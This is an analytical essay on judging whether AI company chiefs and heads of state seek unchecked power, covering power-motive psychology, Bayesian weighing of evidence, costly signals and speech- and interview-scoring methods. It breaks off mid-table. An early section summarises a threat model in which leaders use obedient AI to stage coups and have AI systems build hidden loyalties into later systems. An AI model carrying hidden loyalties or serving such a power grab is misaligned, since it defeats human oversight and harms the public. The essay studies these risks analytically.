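# Inferring the power ambitions of AI company leaders and heads of state from words and conduct

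## What counts as a motive for power, and what would be evidence of one

Inferring a leader's power ambitions means judging, from the outside, whether that person wants to gain power and keep it. Psychologists, historians and intelligence analysts have tried to do this with heads of state for decades. Because few heads of state will take a personality test, they work from speeches, interviews, biography and conduct, which psychologists call at-a-distance profiling. People now ask the same question about the heads of the leading AI companies.

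A leader's motives matter more if AI removes the need for other people's cooperation. Today even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the state and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes how a ruler or company chief could replace the soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. A chief executive could also order AI systems to build hidden loyalties into later systems, and a few insiders could keep the best tools for hacking, weapons design and strategy to themselves. The argument concerns systems far more capable than those of early 2025, and most of the safeguards that Forethought proposes, such as audits and shared access, do not depend on knowing a leader's motives.

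### Four things people mean by "wanting power"

In the broadest sense, a motive for power is a lasting disposition to seek influence over other people, or the standing that brings it. Psychologists call this the power motive. Schultheiss and Brunstein (2002), in *Inhibited Power Motivation and Persuasive Communication*, define it as an enduring capacity to take pleasure in having an impact on others. In the scoring manual they used, a story character who helps or impresses someone counts towards the power motive, as does one who controls someone, so plenty of teachers and campaigners would score high.

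Wanting control of one's own company or office is a narrower motive. A founder may want to be impossible to fire, and a minister may want the last word inside the ministry, without either wanting any say over the rest of society. Courts, competitors, regulators and voters remain in place. Such control becomes more worrying as the company or office grows more powerful, which is why people are more concerned about a founder's control of an AI company than of a shoe company.

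A leader may also seek power as a means to something else, such as getting rich, winning a war or keeping a dangerous technology out of worse hands, and would in principle give it up if the goal could be reached another way. Outside a laboratory, it is very hard to tell this leader from one who enjoys power for its own sake. *Allure of Power* (2025) describes an experiment by Pikulina and Tergiman (2020) in which participants could pay a fixed fee for the right to choose another player's earnings, anywhere from $0 to $16.30. The buyer gained no money from the choice, and the players never learned whose decision had counted, so the only thing to gain was the power itself. Some people still paid. No real chief executive or president faces such a clean choice, because high office brings money, safety and the ability to get things done along with the power. Wanting power as a means isn't harmless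 either, since someone convinced that only they can be trusted with a vital task may cling to power as hard as someone who simply likes it.

The meaning of "motive for power" that matters most for the argument about AI is power ambition, the wish to hold power that others cannot check or take back. A politician who loves office but leaves after losing an election can have a very strong power motive without power ambition. Energy, dominance in meetings and a taste for big stages all fit a wish for influence, but evidence of power ambition should appear, if at all, in how a leader treats the people and rules that could remove them from power.

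A motive for power may not show in someone's conduct, because a person can want power without planning to seize it. Political scientist Yarhi-Milo's study of how governments read their adversaries, *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), sorts states' intentions into expansionist, opportunistic and status quo. Opportunistic states would like more power but do not pursue it while the likely losses look high. This category fits individuals just as well. Forethought similarly guesses that leaders might only think about seizing power once a clear opportunity appears. If so, years of good behaviour under strong checks are weak evidence about what the same person would do without them.

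### Power for oneself and power for others

The psychologist David McClelland argued for much of his career that the power motive has a good side. For *Power Is the Great Motivator*, McClelland and Burnham (1976) scored the themes in short stories written by managers from large American corporations. Over 70% of the more than 50 managers surveyed at one company scored higher on power motivation than the average person. The better managers, judged by the morale of their staff, tended to score higher still. The best predictor of high morale was a need for power that exceeded the need to be liked, which was found in 80% of the better sales managers and 10% of the poorer ones.

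McClelland then divided the motive by whom the power serves. He called it socialized power when people wrote stories full of both power and restraint, whose heroes tend to use power on someone else's behalf. He called it personal power when the stories were about power but showed no sign of restraint. In his studies, people in this second group were more likely to be rude, drink too much, try to exploit others sexually and collect prestige symbols such as fancy cars. Staff of personal-power managers had often been loyal to the individual and fell into disorder when that manager left, while staff of socialized-power managers were attached to the institution and carried on.

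Later researchers have found the same split with other tests. *How Personalized and Socialized Power Motivation Facilitate Antisocial and Prosocial Decision-Making* (Magee and Langner, 2008) found in two studies that people high in personal power motivation made more antisocial decisions in a conflict, while those high in socialized power motivation made more prosocial decisions in a healthcare setting. *The benefits of prosocial power motivation in leadership* (Friederichs, Waldenmeier and Baumann, 2023) tested 383 executives by showing them ambiguous pictures and asking what the main character was doing. Answers such as "She wants to help the sitting person" and "She berates the other person" both count as expressions of the power motive, one prosocial and the other dominant. Executives who were better at regulating their emotions gave more prosocial answers. All 383 had volunteered for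 the tests as part of self-development counselling, so they may not resemble executives in general.

Researchers measure restraint crudely, by counting how often the word "not" appears in a person's stories. Schultheiss and Brunstein report that scores correlated at 0.57 when people retook the test after two weeks and at 0.51 after four. They call this satisfactory, and it may be for comparing groups. But a correlation of 0.51 means that the first score accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the second, which is thin support for a verdict on one leader.

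Restraint also makes power-motivated people more persuasive. Schultheiss and Brunstein had 68 German students and workers argue a position on animal testing to a stranger. Among participants who had first imagined the task vividly, observers rated those high in both power motivation and restraint as the most persuasive, mainly because they spoke more fluently, gestured more and raised their eyebrows more. There was no such effect among participants who had not imagined the task. A leader with this profile will tend to make a good impression regardless of how he or she plans to use power.

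The distinction between personal and socialized power concerns who benefits. It leaves out whether anyone can take the power back, which is central to power ambition. A ruler could sincerely want permanent, unchecked power for the good of everyone else. McClelland and Burnham found that even their institution-minded managers, the admirable ones, believed strongly in centralized authority. A person's manner is no better a guide to motive. One sales manager in their study, whom they call George Prentice, had colleagues who thought he would "walk over his grandmother" to get ahead, yet his stories put him in the institution-minded group. He had picked up the bullying from executives above him and began to drop it after a workshop.

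### How much a piece of evidence should count

Suppose an observer learns that a leader has done something that looks ambitious. How much should that change the observer's mind? It depends on two quantities. One is the base rate, meaning how common power ambition is among leaders of this sort before anything is known about the individual. The other is the likelihood ratio: how much more often leaders with the ambition do this thing than leaders without it. Bayes' rule combines them. Writing A for "has power ambition" and E for the evidence:

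P(A given E) = P(E given A) × P(A) ÷ [P(E given A) × P(A) + P(E given not A) × P(not A)]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 leaders have power ambition, a base rate of 10%. Suppose also that 80% of the ambitious leaders commit some common act, such as pushing out a rival, and that 60% of the others do too. Then 620 leaders have committed the act, and only 80 of them, or about 13%, are ambitious. An observer who sees the act learns almost nothing, even though most ambitious leaders commit it. If a rarer act is committed by 30% of the ambitious leaders but only 3% of the others, then 30 ambitious leaders and 27 others have committed it, and the probability that one of them is ambitious rises to about 53%.

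| | Common act | Rare act |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious leaders who do it | 80% | 30% |
| Other leaders who do it | 60% | 3% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.3 | 10 |
| Probability of ambition if the leader does it | 13% | 53% |
| Probability of ambition if the leader does not | 5% | 7% |

If a leader never commits the rare act (bottom row), that only slightly lowers the probability that the leader is ambitious, because most ambitious leaders never commit it either.

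The base rate matters just as much. If only 1% of leaders had power ambition, the rare act would raise the probability to about 9%. Nobody knows the true figure for AI company chiefs or heads of state, so any percentage that an observer attaches to a named person rests partly on a guess. Researchers do have a rough base rate for the broader power motive, but it is so high that a high score is weak evidence of power ambition. About 70% of the managers whom McClelland and Burnham surveyed scored above the average person. If the same share of leaders without power ambition did, and every leader with it did, an above-average score would raise a 10% prior to just under 14%.

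Most of the mistakes come from the second half of the likelihood ratio. Observers ask whether an ambitious person would do this and forget to ask how many other people would. Correspondence bias, the tendency to explain conduct by character when circumstances would account for it, makes this habit worse. For example, someone planning a coup would want AI systems that obey their boss, but Forethought points out that loyal AI would serve the immediate interests of heads of state and AI executives whether or not they planned to seize power. If nearly all leaders want loyal AI, the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

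Accumulating weak evidence also helps less than it seems to. Three common acts, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, would together raise a 10% prior to about 21%, but only if the acts are independent. If one boardroom crisis produces all three, they are closer to one piece of evidence counted three times.

Real observers do not reason this way, even professionals with a great deal at stake. Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on how British officials read Nazi Germany and how the Carter and Reagan administrations read the Soviet Union. She argues that decision-makers notice evidence that suits what they already believe and give too much weight to vivid impressions, especially from meeting the other side in person. The cases fitted this theory better than its rivals. Hawks could explain away even a concession that required real sacrifice as a trick.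 She did not try to establish who had been right, so the study shows how people weigh evidence about intentions but not how often they get it wrong.

### Signals, indices and the price of a lie

Leaders know that people are watching them, and the political scientist Robert Jervis built a theory around this fact in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). He separated signals, which an actor can send at will, from indices, which are hard to fake. Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis* (2000), a short survey of his work, that an index is hard to fake either because faking it would demand too much or because it is too much a part of what the actor is. A leader's speech about humility is a signal, while how the leader treats a subordinate who has just overruled them, when they think nobody will hear of it, is closer to an index.

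Snyder equates the pair with cheap talk and costly signals, the terms most scholars now use. The match is loose, because a costly signal is a message someone chooses to send, while an index can be unintentional. An index stops working once the actor learns that others rely on it and starts to manage it. Observers also need a theory that connects the index to the motive. In Yarhi-Milo's example, an official who believes that troubled governments start wars abroad will read unrest inside a rival state as a warning, but a colleague who doubts that theory will not.

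Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, even if it is false. A sincere chief executive and a scheming one could say equally easily that no single person should control advanced AI, so the statement provides almost no evidence of motive (its likelihood ratio is near 1). Observers also cannot count on detecting a lie from the speaker's manner.

Some statements can still be evidence. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) shows how threats between states can carry information even when making them takes no resources. A threat may damage the whole relationship with the other side, so a state that cares little about the issue has a reason not to bluff. The same logic suggests paying more attention to statements that someone hiding an ambition for power would have reason to avoid. A leader who announces that he ought to hold lasting control alarms employees,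 investors and regulators and gets little in return, whereas disclaiming any such wish alarms nobody.

A costly signal is an act that would be expensive for someone who lacked the intention it expresses. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts the costs by when the sender pays and whether later conduct changes the bill. Translated to a company chief who promises to accept outside oversight, they might look like this:

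- Sunk costs, paid now and gone for good: giving up valuable voting rights without compensation.
- Tied hands, where the cost falls only on someone who backs out: a contract with a heavy penalty for dismissing the overseers.
- Installment costs, which fall due later whatever happens: a binding commitment to fund an independent auditor every year.
- Reducible costs, paid now but recoverable by keeping the promise: a large deposit that the chief gets back once the oversight body is running.

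In Quek's experiments, low-cost versions of the first three signals persuaded people no better than costless ones. Only high costs made them more credible. Reducible costs, however, increased credibility even when they were low. These results describe what observers believe, not whether they are right.

To be good evidence about a leader's desire for power, a sacrifice must also be one that a power-seeker would be reluctant to make. A billionaire who gives away a fortune has made a real sacrifice, but someone who wants unchecked power and cares little for money could make it too. Giving up the ability to block one's own dismissal is far more informative, because it means giving up power itself. A refusal to give up control counts against a leader much less than a real surrender of control counts in their favour, because a leader with no ambition for power may also refuse, fearing that whoever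 takes over will be worse.

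## Scoring the power motive in leaders' speeches

Since 1970, psychologists have tried to measure leaders' power motives by counting certain kinds of phrase in their speeches. David Winter of the University of Michigan did much of this work and explains the method in a chapter of Post's *The Psychological Assessment of Political Leaders* (2003). The method is appealing partly because coders can ignore what leaders claim to want. Winter reports that politicians can argue for or against almost any policy with or without power imagery, and that people's scores are usually only weakly related to what they say their goals are. A chief executive who promises never to seek control over anyone could still give a speech full of power imagery.

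### From stories about pictures to speeches

The method began with a test from the 1930s in which people made up stories about vague pictures. Psychologists hoped the stories would reveal motives that people could not or would not report. McClelland and his colleagues later used experiments to work out how to score the stories. To find signs of a power motive, researchers tried to arouse it in some people and compared their stories with those of a neutral group. They tested candidates for student government while officials were counting the votes, showed people a film of President Kennedy's inauguration, and had others play protesters about to confront the police. After much refinement, the differences between the groups' stories became the scoring categories.

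Winter and others adapted the categories to speeches, interviews and diplomatic messages. A coder records a power image when a person, group or country in the text is concerned with any of these:

- taking strong, forceful action that affects other people or the world
- controlling or regulating others
- trying to influence, persuade or convince someone, or to prove a point
- giving help or advice that nobody asked for
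- impressing others, or protecting a reputation
- provoking a strong emotion in someone else

The experiments identified phrases that people use more often when something has just stirred their interest in power. Concluding that a president who often uses such phrases has a lasting wish for power is a large further step, and it requires evidence from studies of leaders themselves.

Coders train on practice texts until they reach at least 85% agreement with an expert on categories and a correlation above 0.85 with the expert's scores. Winter recommends shuffling the texts, keeping coders unaware of the hypothesis, and sometimes masking names and dates. Long speeches contain more images than short ones, so coders report images per 1,000 words.

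That number means little until the researcher compares it with other leaders' numbers for the same kind of text. The usual formula sets the comparison group's average at 50 and its standard deviation (a measure of how widely the group's scores spread) at 10:

Standardized score = 50 + 10 × (leader's count − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The first inaugural addresses of the presidents from Washington to Clinton average 6.49 power images per 1,000 words, with a standard deviation of 2.01. Ulysses Grant has the lowest rate, 3.51, which converts to a standardized score of 35. Harry Truman has the highest, 11.98, which converts to a score of 77.

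### A worked example

Imagine that the head of a company says this in a keynote speech:

> Last year our engineers built the fastest model in the industry. I want to thank the families who put up with the late nights. When regulators hesitated, we persuaded them to let hospitals use it. Today the whole world is watching this company. We sent a team to advise schools that had not asked for help. Next year our data centres will draw more power.

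Going by Winter's outline of the categories (the full manual is much more detailed), a coder would probably score it like this:

| Phrase | Score |
|---|---|
| built the fastest model in the industry | Achievement: success in competition |
| thank the families | Affiliation: warm feelings towards others |
| persuaded them | Power: persuasion |
| the whole world is watching | Power: prestige |
| advise schools that had not asked | Power: unsolicited help |
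| draw more power | None: the word means electricity here |

Three power images in 65 words is a rate of 46 per 1,000, almost four times Truman's, because the passage is invented and has more power images than a real one would. Suppose the whole speech runs to 1,500 words and contains 12 power images, or 8 per 1,000, and that 20 other company chiefs, speaking at similar events, average 6 per 1,000 with a standard deviation of 2. The speaker's standardized score is 50 + 10 × (8 − 6) ÷ 2 = 60. If scores follow a bell curve, about one chief in six would score 60 or higher.

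A score of 60 is only a rough estimate. With three fewer images in the whole speech, the speaker would have scored exactly average. Winter puts the reliability of speech scores over time at 0.62 to 0.77. By the standard formula for measurement error, this gives a margin of roughly 10 points either way, so the speaker's true score could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 70.

The choice of comparison group can matter even more. If the other chiefs had averaged 10 images with a standard deviation of 2.5, the same speech would score 42. Winter had this problem with Ross Perot, the businessman who ran for president in 1992. Perot's rate of achievement imagery was about the same in his magazine interviews as in his later campaign announcement. But the rate looked very high compared with world leaders' interviews and below average compared with the other candidates' announcements. Winter suggests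 that other business leaders might have been a better comparison for the interviews. Anyone scoring the heads of AI companies would need to compare them with other business leaders speaking on similar occasions.

Researchers have scored the motives of business people before, though mostly for other purposes. Achievement imagery in three carmakers' annual letters to stockholders from 1952 to 1980 predicted each company's later market share. Mutual fund managers with high power motivation had more volatile portfolios. Neither result shows whether an executive wanted to escape anyone's control.

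### What the scores predict about presidents

Donley and Winter (1970), in *Measuring the motives of public officials at a distance*, scored inaugural addresses from 1905 to 1969 for power and achievement motives. The scores were closely related to historians' and political scientists' views of each administration. However, the period covers only twelve presidents, and Donley and Winter called the study exploratory.

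For *Leader appeal, leader performance, and the motive profiles of leaders and followers* (1987), Winter went back to George Washington and scored the first inaugural addresses of 34 presidents. He also estimated the motives of American society in each period from its popular literature. Presidents whose motives matched their society's did better in elections. Rated greatness and several outcomes involving war and peace went instead with the president's own motives. Winter's extension of this work in 1991 gave these correlations with power imagery:

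| Outcome | Correlation with power imagery |
|---|---|
| Entering a war | 0.52 |
| Historians' rating of greatness | 0.40 |
| Assassination attempt | 0.40 |
| Historians' rating of idealism | 0.19 |
| Scandal | 0.01 |
| Arms limitation treaty | −0.05 |

The first three are statistically significant but imprecise. With 34 presidents, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.65, which ranges from almost no relationship to a strong one.

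Testing many outcomes also makes some correlations look significant by chance. *Philosopher-King or Polarizing Politician?* (Winter, 2011), a profile of Barack Obama, lists 32 correlations between eight presidential outcomes and four measures of motive. Eight are significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce one or two. Some of the correlations are therefore probably real, but it is hard to know which would hold up with new presidents. The correlation between power and greatness is 0.41, which Winter points out explains only about 17% of the variance in greatness. George W. Bush, for example, scored quite high on power, but most observers at the time did not consider him a great president.

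Spangler and House (1991) reported a much tighter fit, with presidents' motives explaining up to 59% of the variance in presidential performance. House, Spangler and Woycke (1990) combined motives with charisma and explained 37% of the variance in overall performance, 41% in economic performance and 45% in domestic social performance. These figures measure how well a formula fits presidents whose records the researchers already knew. With so few presidents, even useless predictors seem to explain some of the variance. Four columns of random numbers would account for about 12% of it among 34 presidents, on average. A better test would be to fix the formula and then apply it to presidents who take office afterwards.

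Historians rate presidents knowing how each presidency turned out, and they tend to rate wartime presidents highly, so the findings on war and greatness may not be fully independent. They also know the speeches, so a stirring inaugural address could raise both a president's power score and reputation even if it were a poor guide to the president's motives.

Political language has also changed. The first nine presidents in Winter's table average 5.3 power images per 1,000 words, and the nine from Truman to Clinton average 8.6. Anything else that became more common over those two centuries would tend to correlate with power imagery, whatever the individual presidents were like.

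### Wars and crises

Winter also scored interviews with 22 political leaders from southern Africa, including heads of state, cabinet ministers and exiled guerrilla leaders. Experts separately rated how likely each leader was to start, support or continue an armed conflict, and leaders who used more power imagery got markedly higher ratings. The experts also rated how strongly each leader was motivated by power, but those ratings had a correlation of only 0.14 with their ratings of readiness for violence. Counting images therefore matched the violence ratings better than the experts' own judgments of power motivation did. But the violence ratings were also expert opinions, and they concerned violence between groups, which a leader can pursue without wanting to escape checks at home.

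In other work, Winter scored the statements of whole governments. In the speeches that British sovereigns give at the opening of Parliament, power imagery rose and affiliation imagery fell in the years just before Britain entered a war. Messages between Britain and Germany followed the same pattern in July 1914, as the crisis leading to the First World War worsened. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which ended peacefully, power imagery fell and affiliation imagery rose.

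Winter then matched nine crises that led to war or armed intervention with nine that did not. No single type of document exists for all of them, so he compared like with like inside each pair, using a president's diary for one and press conferences for another. Power imagery was higher in the war crises overall (F = 18.11, p < 0.001), meaning that a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times if there were no real difference. The individual pairs were less uniform. In this table, a positive number means that power imagery was higher, relative to affiliation imagery, in the crisis that led to fighting:

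| Crisis that led to fighting | Crisis that did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and Hungary, 1956 | Soviet Union and Poland, 1956 | 2.21* |
| First World War, 1914 | Balkan crises, 1909–1912 | 0.97* |
| Mexican War | Oregon boundary dispute | 0.92* |
| Bay of Pigs, 1961 | Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 | 0.62 |
| Vietnam, 1964–65 | Indochina, 1954 | 0.48 |
| Poland, 1939 | Munich, 1938 | 0.46* |
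| American Civil War | Compromise of 1850 | 0.05 |
| Iraq and Kuwait, 1990 | Iraq and Kuwait, 1961 | 0.05 |
| United States and Japan, 1941 | United States and Japan, 1939 | −1.16 |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.

Eight of the nine pairs differ in the direction Winter predicted. If each pair were a coin toss, eight or more would do so about 2% of the time. But two of the eight differences are close to zero, and only four are significant on their own. The exception matters because it is the 1941 crisis, which ended with the attack on Pearl Harbor. A government planning a surprise attack has good reason to sound friendly, which may explain the result. If so, the method would work worst on someone who is hiding a plan, which is when people most want a warning.

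Langner and Winter found a similar pattern in a smaller study, *The Motivational Basis of Concessions and Compromise*. They scored documents that governments sent one another in four crises, two of which escalated to war. Governments whose documents contained more power imagery made fewer concessions, while those whose documents contained more affiliation imagery made more. In a follow-up laboratory experiment, participants replied to a diplomatic letter. The letter's motive imagery affected their replies, and the imagery in those replies was related to the policies they chose.

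That experiment also makes the crisis results harder to read as evidence about a leader's character. If one side's language changes the other side's, some of the power imagery in a crisis comes from the exchange rather than from the leader's own motives. Winter's diagram *A Motivational-Perceptual Model of the Conflict Escalation Process* shows a loop in which one country expresses more power motivation, and the other sees an exaggerated version of it, feels threatened and responds in kind. The decision to fight could also cause the power imagery, since a government that has already made that decision will naturally talk more about force.

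Jason Quinn and Laurel Stone criticized Winter's later book on the crisis research, which compares eight matched pairs of crises, and he replied in a letter to the journal Inference. According to the letter, they objected that in most pairs both crises came from the same conflict, so the two were not independent and the peaceful one had merely postponed the war. They also thought some of his examples did not look like signs of a power motive, and that his main thesis was obvious. They accused him of letting ideology lead him to dismiss constitutional limits and the separation of powers as ways to prevent war.

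Winter answered that he had matched cases closely on purpose, to compare ones that were similar in most respects except the outcome. Mexico and Oregon were separate disputes, as were Hungary and Poland, and the Bay of Pigs came before the missile crisis. He argued that the Compromise of 1850 did delay a war. He also argued that the First World War may have grown out of the same issues as the Balkan crises of 1909 and 1912, but this did not mean that settling those crises only postponed an inevitable war. His scoring categories came from experiments and did not depend on how an example struck a reader. His only doubt about constitutional limits was whether they always work, since power can be used to subvert them.

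For those three pairs, Winter has a good answer to the objection that peace only postponed war. He responds less convincingly to the objection that the episodes are not independent, because matching helps rule out other explanations but does not make linked episodes independent evidence. Winter also chose the pairs himself, and he could have matched many other crises. Langner and Winter's four crises are too few to show whether other pairs would have given the same result. Even if they would, power imagery might accompany the approach to war without helping to cause it.

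### A person or a moment?

James Polk was president during both the Mexican War and the Oregon dispute, and John F. Kennedy during both the Bay of Pigs and the missile crisis. Power imagery differed between each president's two crises, though they came within a year or two of each other. Something about the situation must have caused the difference, because a president's lasting disposition cannot explain it.

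Winter accepts that a leader's scores vary, and treats a motive as a fairly stable disposition that circumstances arouse to different degrees, much as hunger comes and goes. This is reasonable, but it means that a high score could reflect either a strong power motive or an occasion that strongly aroused an average one. Telling these apart requires repeated scores from similar occasions.

A leader's scores can change a lot in a few years, as Bill Clinton's did. His 1991 speech announcing his candidacy scored 45 for power, a little below the average for that campaign's candidates, and his 1993 inaugural address scored 65. Much of that increase came from comparing him with presidents instead of candidates, since his raw rate rose only from 8.04 to 9.59 power images per 1,000 words. His State of the Union messages are easier to compare because the setting barely changes. In them, he used 1.23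 more power images than achievement images per 1,000 words in 1993, 5.84 more in 1995, and 7.02 more in 1996.

Winter thinks Clinton came to enjoy political combat, which helped him recover after his party lost the 1994 congressional elections. But after 1994 Clinton also faced a hostile Congress, which gives any president more occasions to threaten vetoes and issue challenges, whatever his motives. In one 1995 speech he said "I will veto" seven times.

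Clinton's opponent in 1996, Bob Dole, moved in the opposite direction. According to the University of Michigan's *Political psychologist analyzes what makes Bill and Bob run* (2007), Winter found that power dominated Dole's speeches in the mid-1970s, when Dole was Gerald Ford's running mate. From the mid-1980s, power was less prominent and warm relations with others became his main theme. Dole may have mellowed, but by then he was also leading his party in the Senate, a job that depends on getting along with colleagues. Benito Mussolini's power imagery rose after he met Hitler in September 1937. In both cases, it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the man or his circumstances had changed.

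With Obama, the comparison group made most of the difference:

| Obama's speech | Power images per 1,000 words | Comparison group | Standardized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement of candidacy, 2007 | 11.24 | Other 2008 presidential candidates | 47 |
| Acceptance of nomination, 2008 | 9.16 | The four 2008 nominees | 44 |
| Inaugural address, 2009 | 13.78 | Presidents since 1901 | 71 |

Winter offers three explanations. Obama and his advisers may have toned down power imagery before the election because they worried about how white voters would react to a Black candidate who seemed to want power. The comparison groups may have distorted the scores, since several other candidates in 2008 used power imagery at exceptionally high rates. Or his motives may really have changed once he won. The second explanation clearly accounts for some of the difference. Winter's group for the acceptance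 speeches had only four candidates, and one of them, John McCain, scored very high largely because he kept repeating the word "fight". The choice of comparison group also affects the score for the inaugural address. Obama's 13.78 would come out at about 86 instead of 71 if compared with all the presidents from Washington to Clinton. Winter preferred the later group because inaugural addresses have changed so much.

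Other researchers scored Obama's weekly radio addresses and found that his strongest motive was achievement, not power. For Carter and Reagan, by contrast, Winter had found similar profiles across different speeches. So the method sometimes gives consistent results for a leader, but a single speech isn't enough to rely on, and uncertainty about how much a speechwriter wrote makes it less reliable still.

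Winter used the score for Obama's inaugural address to predict that Obama would be charismatic, enjoy the presidency and earn high ratings from historians, and that the United States might enter another war. He had made the war prediction by December 2010, and American forces began bombing Libya the following March. Predicting an event is better evidence than explaining it afterwards, but American presidents have used military force so often that someone could have made the same prediction with some confidence without scoring a speech.

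### The untested outcome

The outcomes in this research include wars, concessions, greatness, scandals, campaign tactics and how many majority opinions a Supreme Court justice writes, but not seizing power. Winter's review in Post lists no study that tested whether power imagery predicts cancelling an election, overstaying a term or stripping a court or legislature of its powers. His later profile of Obama and his work on crises did not test this either.

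American presidents are a poor group for such a test because none of those Winter scored, from Washington to Obama, stayed in office after losing an election or after his final term ended, so there is no difference in conduct for the scores to predict. Truman, who had the highest power score of any president up to Clinton, called the White House a "White Prison" and was glad to leave it. Saddam Hussein, who ruled Iraq as a dictator, scored only 57 for power across eleven interviews, less than one standard deviation above the average for a group of 22 world leaders. The two scores come from different kinds of text and different comparison groups, so they can't be used to rank the men, but they illustrate that a leader who gives up power willingly can score very high and a ruthless dictator can score near the average.

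A proper test would score speeches that leaders gave soon after winning office in many countries with real checks on their power, then compare the scores of leaders who later removed those checks with those of leaders who left them alone. One study came closer than the American ones by scoring the first party-congress reports of five Soviet leaders, from Lenin to Gorbachev. But it related the scores to leadership style, and five people who had already risen to the top of a one-party state are not enough to settle the question. Without the broader comparison, nobody knows how much more likely a high power score is among leaders with power ambitions than among leaders without them.

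## Trait scores from interviews and the move to computer coding

Aides write much of what leaders say in speeches, so the political scientist Margaret Hermann built her method around interviews, where leaders have less time to plan and must mostly choose their own words. Leadership Trait Analysis, which she explains in another chapter of Post's 2003 book, scores seven traits from a leader's answers: need for power, belief in one's own ability to control events, self-confidence, conceptual complexity, distrust of others, bias towards one's own group, and focus on tasks over relationships. Hermann considers 50 answers of at least 100 words each enough for an adequate profile. She wants them to cover different topics, settings and periods in office, so that a leader's mood in one week does not determine the scores.

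Operational code analysis, a related method that measures leaders' beliefs about politics, mostly uses prepared speeches rather than the spontaneous answers Hermann prefers. Kesgin and McCormick (2025), in *Introducing the American Women Political Leaders' Operational Codes Dataset*, left out interviews, debates and town halls, citing earlier work which holds that speeches give more insight into a leader's beliefs. Speeches may be better for measuring settled beliefs, and interviews for measuring habits. But Hermann's case for interviews is weaker when a leader has rehearsed answers to the obvious questions, as many chief executives have.

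### Counting verbs

To score need for power, a coder looks at the verbs in each answer and asks whether the speaker is trying to gain, keep or restore power over someone. Threats, accusations and attacks count, as do unrequested advice, attempts to regulate others, and efforts to impress people or protect a reputation. Persuasion counts unless the aim is to reach agreement. Hermann's list closely resembles Winter's, but Winter divides the number of images by the number of words, while Hermann calculates the percentage of verbs in each answer that show a need for power and then averages the percentages.

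Suppose a company chief gives three answers (a real profile would need far more):

| Answer | Verbs | Verbs showing need for power | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a dispute with a regulator | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| On how the company began | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| On a competitor | 25 | 10 | 40% |

The average is 30%. If leaders in the comparison group average 26% with a standard deviation of 5 points, this leader is 0.8 standard deviations above them, which analysts would usually call moderate. If the analyst instead pools all the verbs, 19 of 55 show a need for power. That is 35%, or 1.7 standard deviations above the group, which most analysts would call high. The choice of questions also affects the score. If the interviewer had asked only about the company's early days, the same person would have looked unusually uninterested in power.

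Hermann scores belief in control from verbs as well, by counting how often the speaker, or a group the speaker identifies with, takes responsibility for planning or starting an action. She combines the two traits to predict how a leader will respond to political constraints:

| | Low need for power | High need for power |
|---|---|---|
| High belief in control | Challenges constraints openly, but often handles people badly and fails | Challenges constraints skilfully, both openly and behind the scenes |
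| Low belief in control | Respects constraints and works within them | Challenges constraints indirectly, behind the scenes |

This comes closer to power ambition than anything in Winter's system, because it concerns how leaders treat limits on what they can do. But Hermann counts public opinion, opposition parties and reluctant allies as constraints, and leaders often challenge these by legitimate means. A prime minister who pushes an unpopular treaty through parliament and one who shuts parliament down are both challenging constraints, but only the second is escaping a check on power. Either could score high on both traits.

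### Profiler Plus

Coding by hand is slow, which long kept these studies small. A program called Profiler Plus now does most of the coding by applying fixed rules to each sentence. Kesgin and McCormick used it to score 870 speeches by 172 American women politicians, more than a million words in all. It also scores the same text the same way every time, whereas human coders may disagree or tire. But it can repeat its mistakes consistently too. If its rules treat "fight" as a forceful act, it will raise a leader's power score whenever they talk about fighting cancer.

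Software scores and hand-coded scores are also on different scales. The 87 heads of state in Hermann's hand-coded comparison group averaged about 50% for need for power, while software-scored groups of world leaders tend to average around half that. The groups contain different people, so the software may not account for the whole gap. But anyone who compared new software scores with Hermann's averages would conclude that almost every current leader had a low need for power.

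Readers often cannot check whether a comparison group is suitable. Kesgin and McCormick complain that researchers have usually reported only how many leaders are in a group, not who they are. The Psychological Characteristics of Leaders dataset (2022) is an exception that identifies its members, but most of them are men and many are Western. Kesgin and McCormick built a new group from the 52 women with at least four speeches in their collection. These women expressed a stronger belief in their control over historical events than the 13 presidents since 1945 did. Yet a small study by Brummer, using Hermann's traits, had found that male leaders believed more strongly in their ability to control events. Both results could be true, since the two studies covered different leaders, but measures with similar names may also capture different things.

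Statistical models can reproduce trait scores quite well. *Predicting the leader's blueprint* (Bouare, 2025), a doctoral thesis, applied seven machine-learning methods to the same 2022 dataset and explained 69% to 90% of the variance in leaders' trait scores from features of their language. The good fit is unsurprising, since the scores were derived from the leaders' words, and it is little evidence that the scores are right. Predicting something the leaders later did would be a more useful test.

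### Language models as motive coders

Counting fixed words never worked well for Winter's kind of motive imagery, because the same word can express a motive in one sentence and not in another. Language models handle context much better. *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'* (2025) describes models, trained on 85,028 sentences, that mostly replace the experts who score people's stories about ambiguous pictures. For the power motive, the models' scores for each person agreed with human scores at 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. In four earlier studies listed in the paper's *Supplemental Material*, single human coders agreed with one another at 0.65 to 0.81. When three new coders reviewed sentences on which the models and the original coders strongly disagreed, they agreed with the models 85% of the time.

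Two other groups have built similar tools. *Automatically Coding Implicit Motives in Picture Story Exercises* reports that one tool, the Automated Motive Coder, is about as accurate as expert coders and works in several languages. The other uses a language model called ELECTRA, which Ring and his colleagues trained on more than 350,000 sentences (Ring, 2026, *Motivational Computing*).

The three tools can give quite different scores to the same text. Ring (2026), in *Comparing automated Implicit Motive models*, ran them on 1,358 sentences from the manual that Winter wrote to train human coders. Of these, 189 contain power imagery:

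| Tool | Power sentences found | Other sentences wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Correlation with the manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 143 | 21 | 164 | 0.78 |
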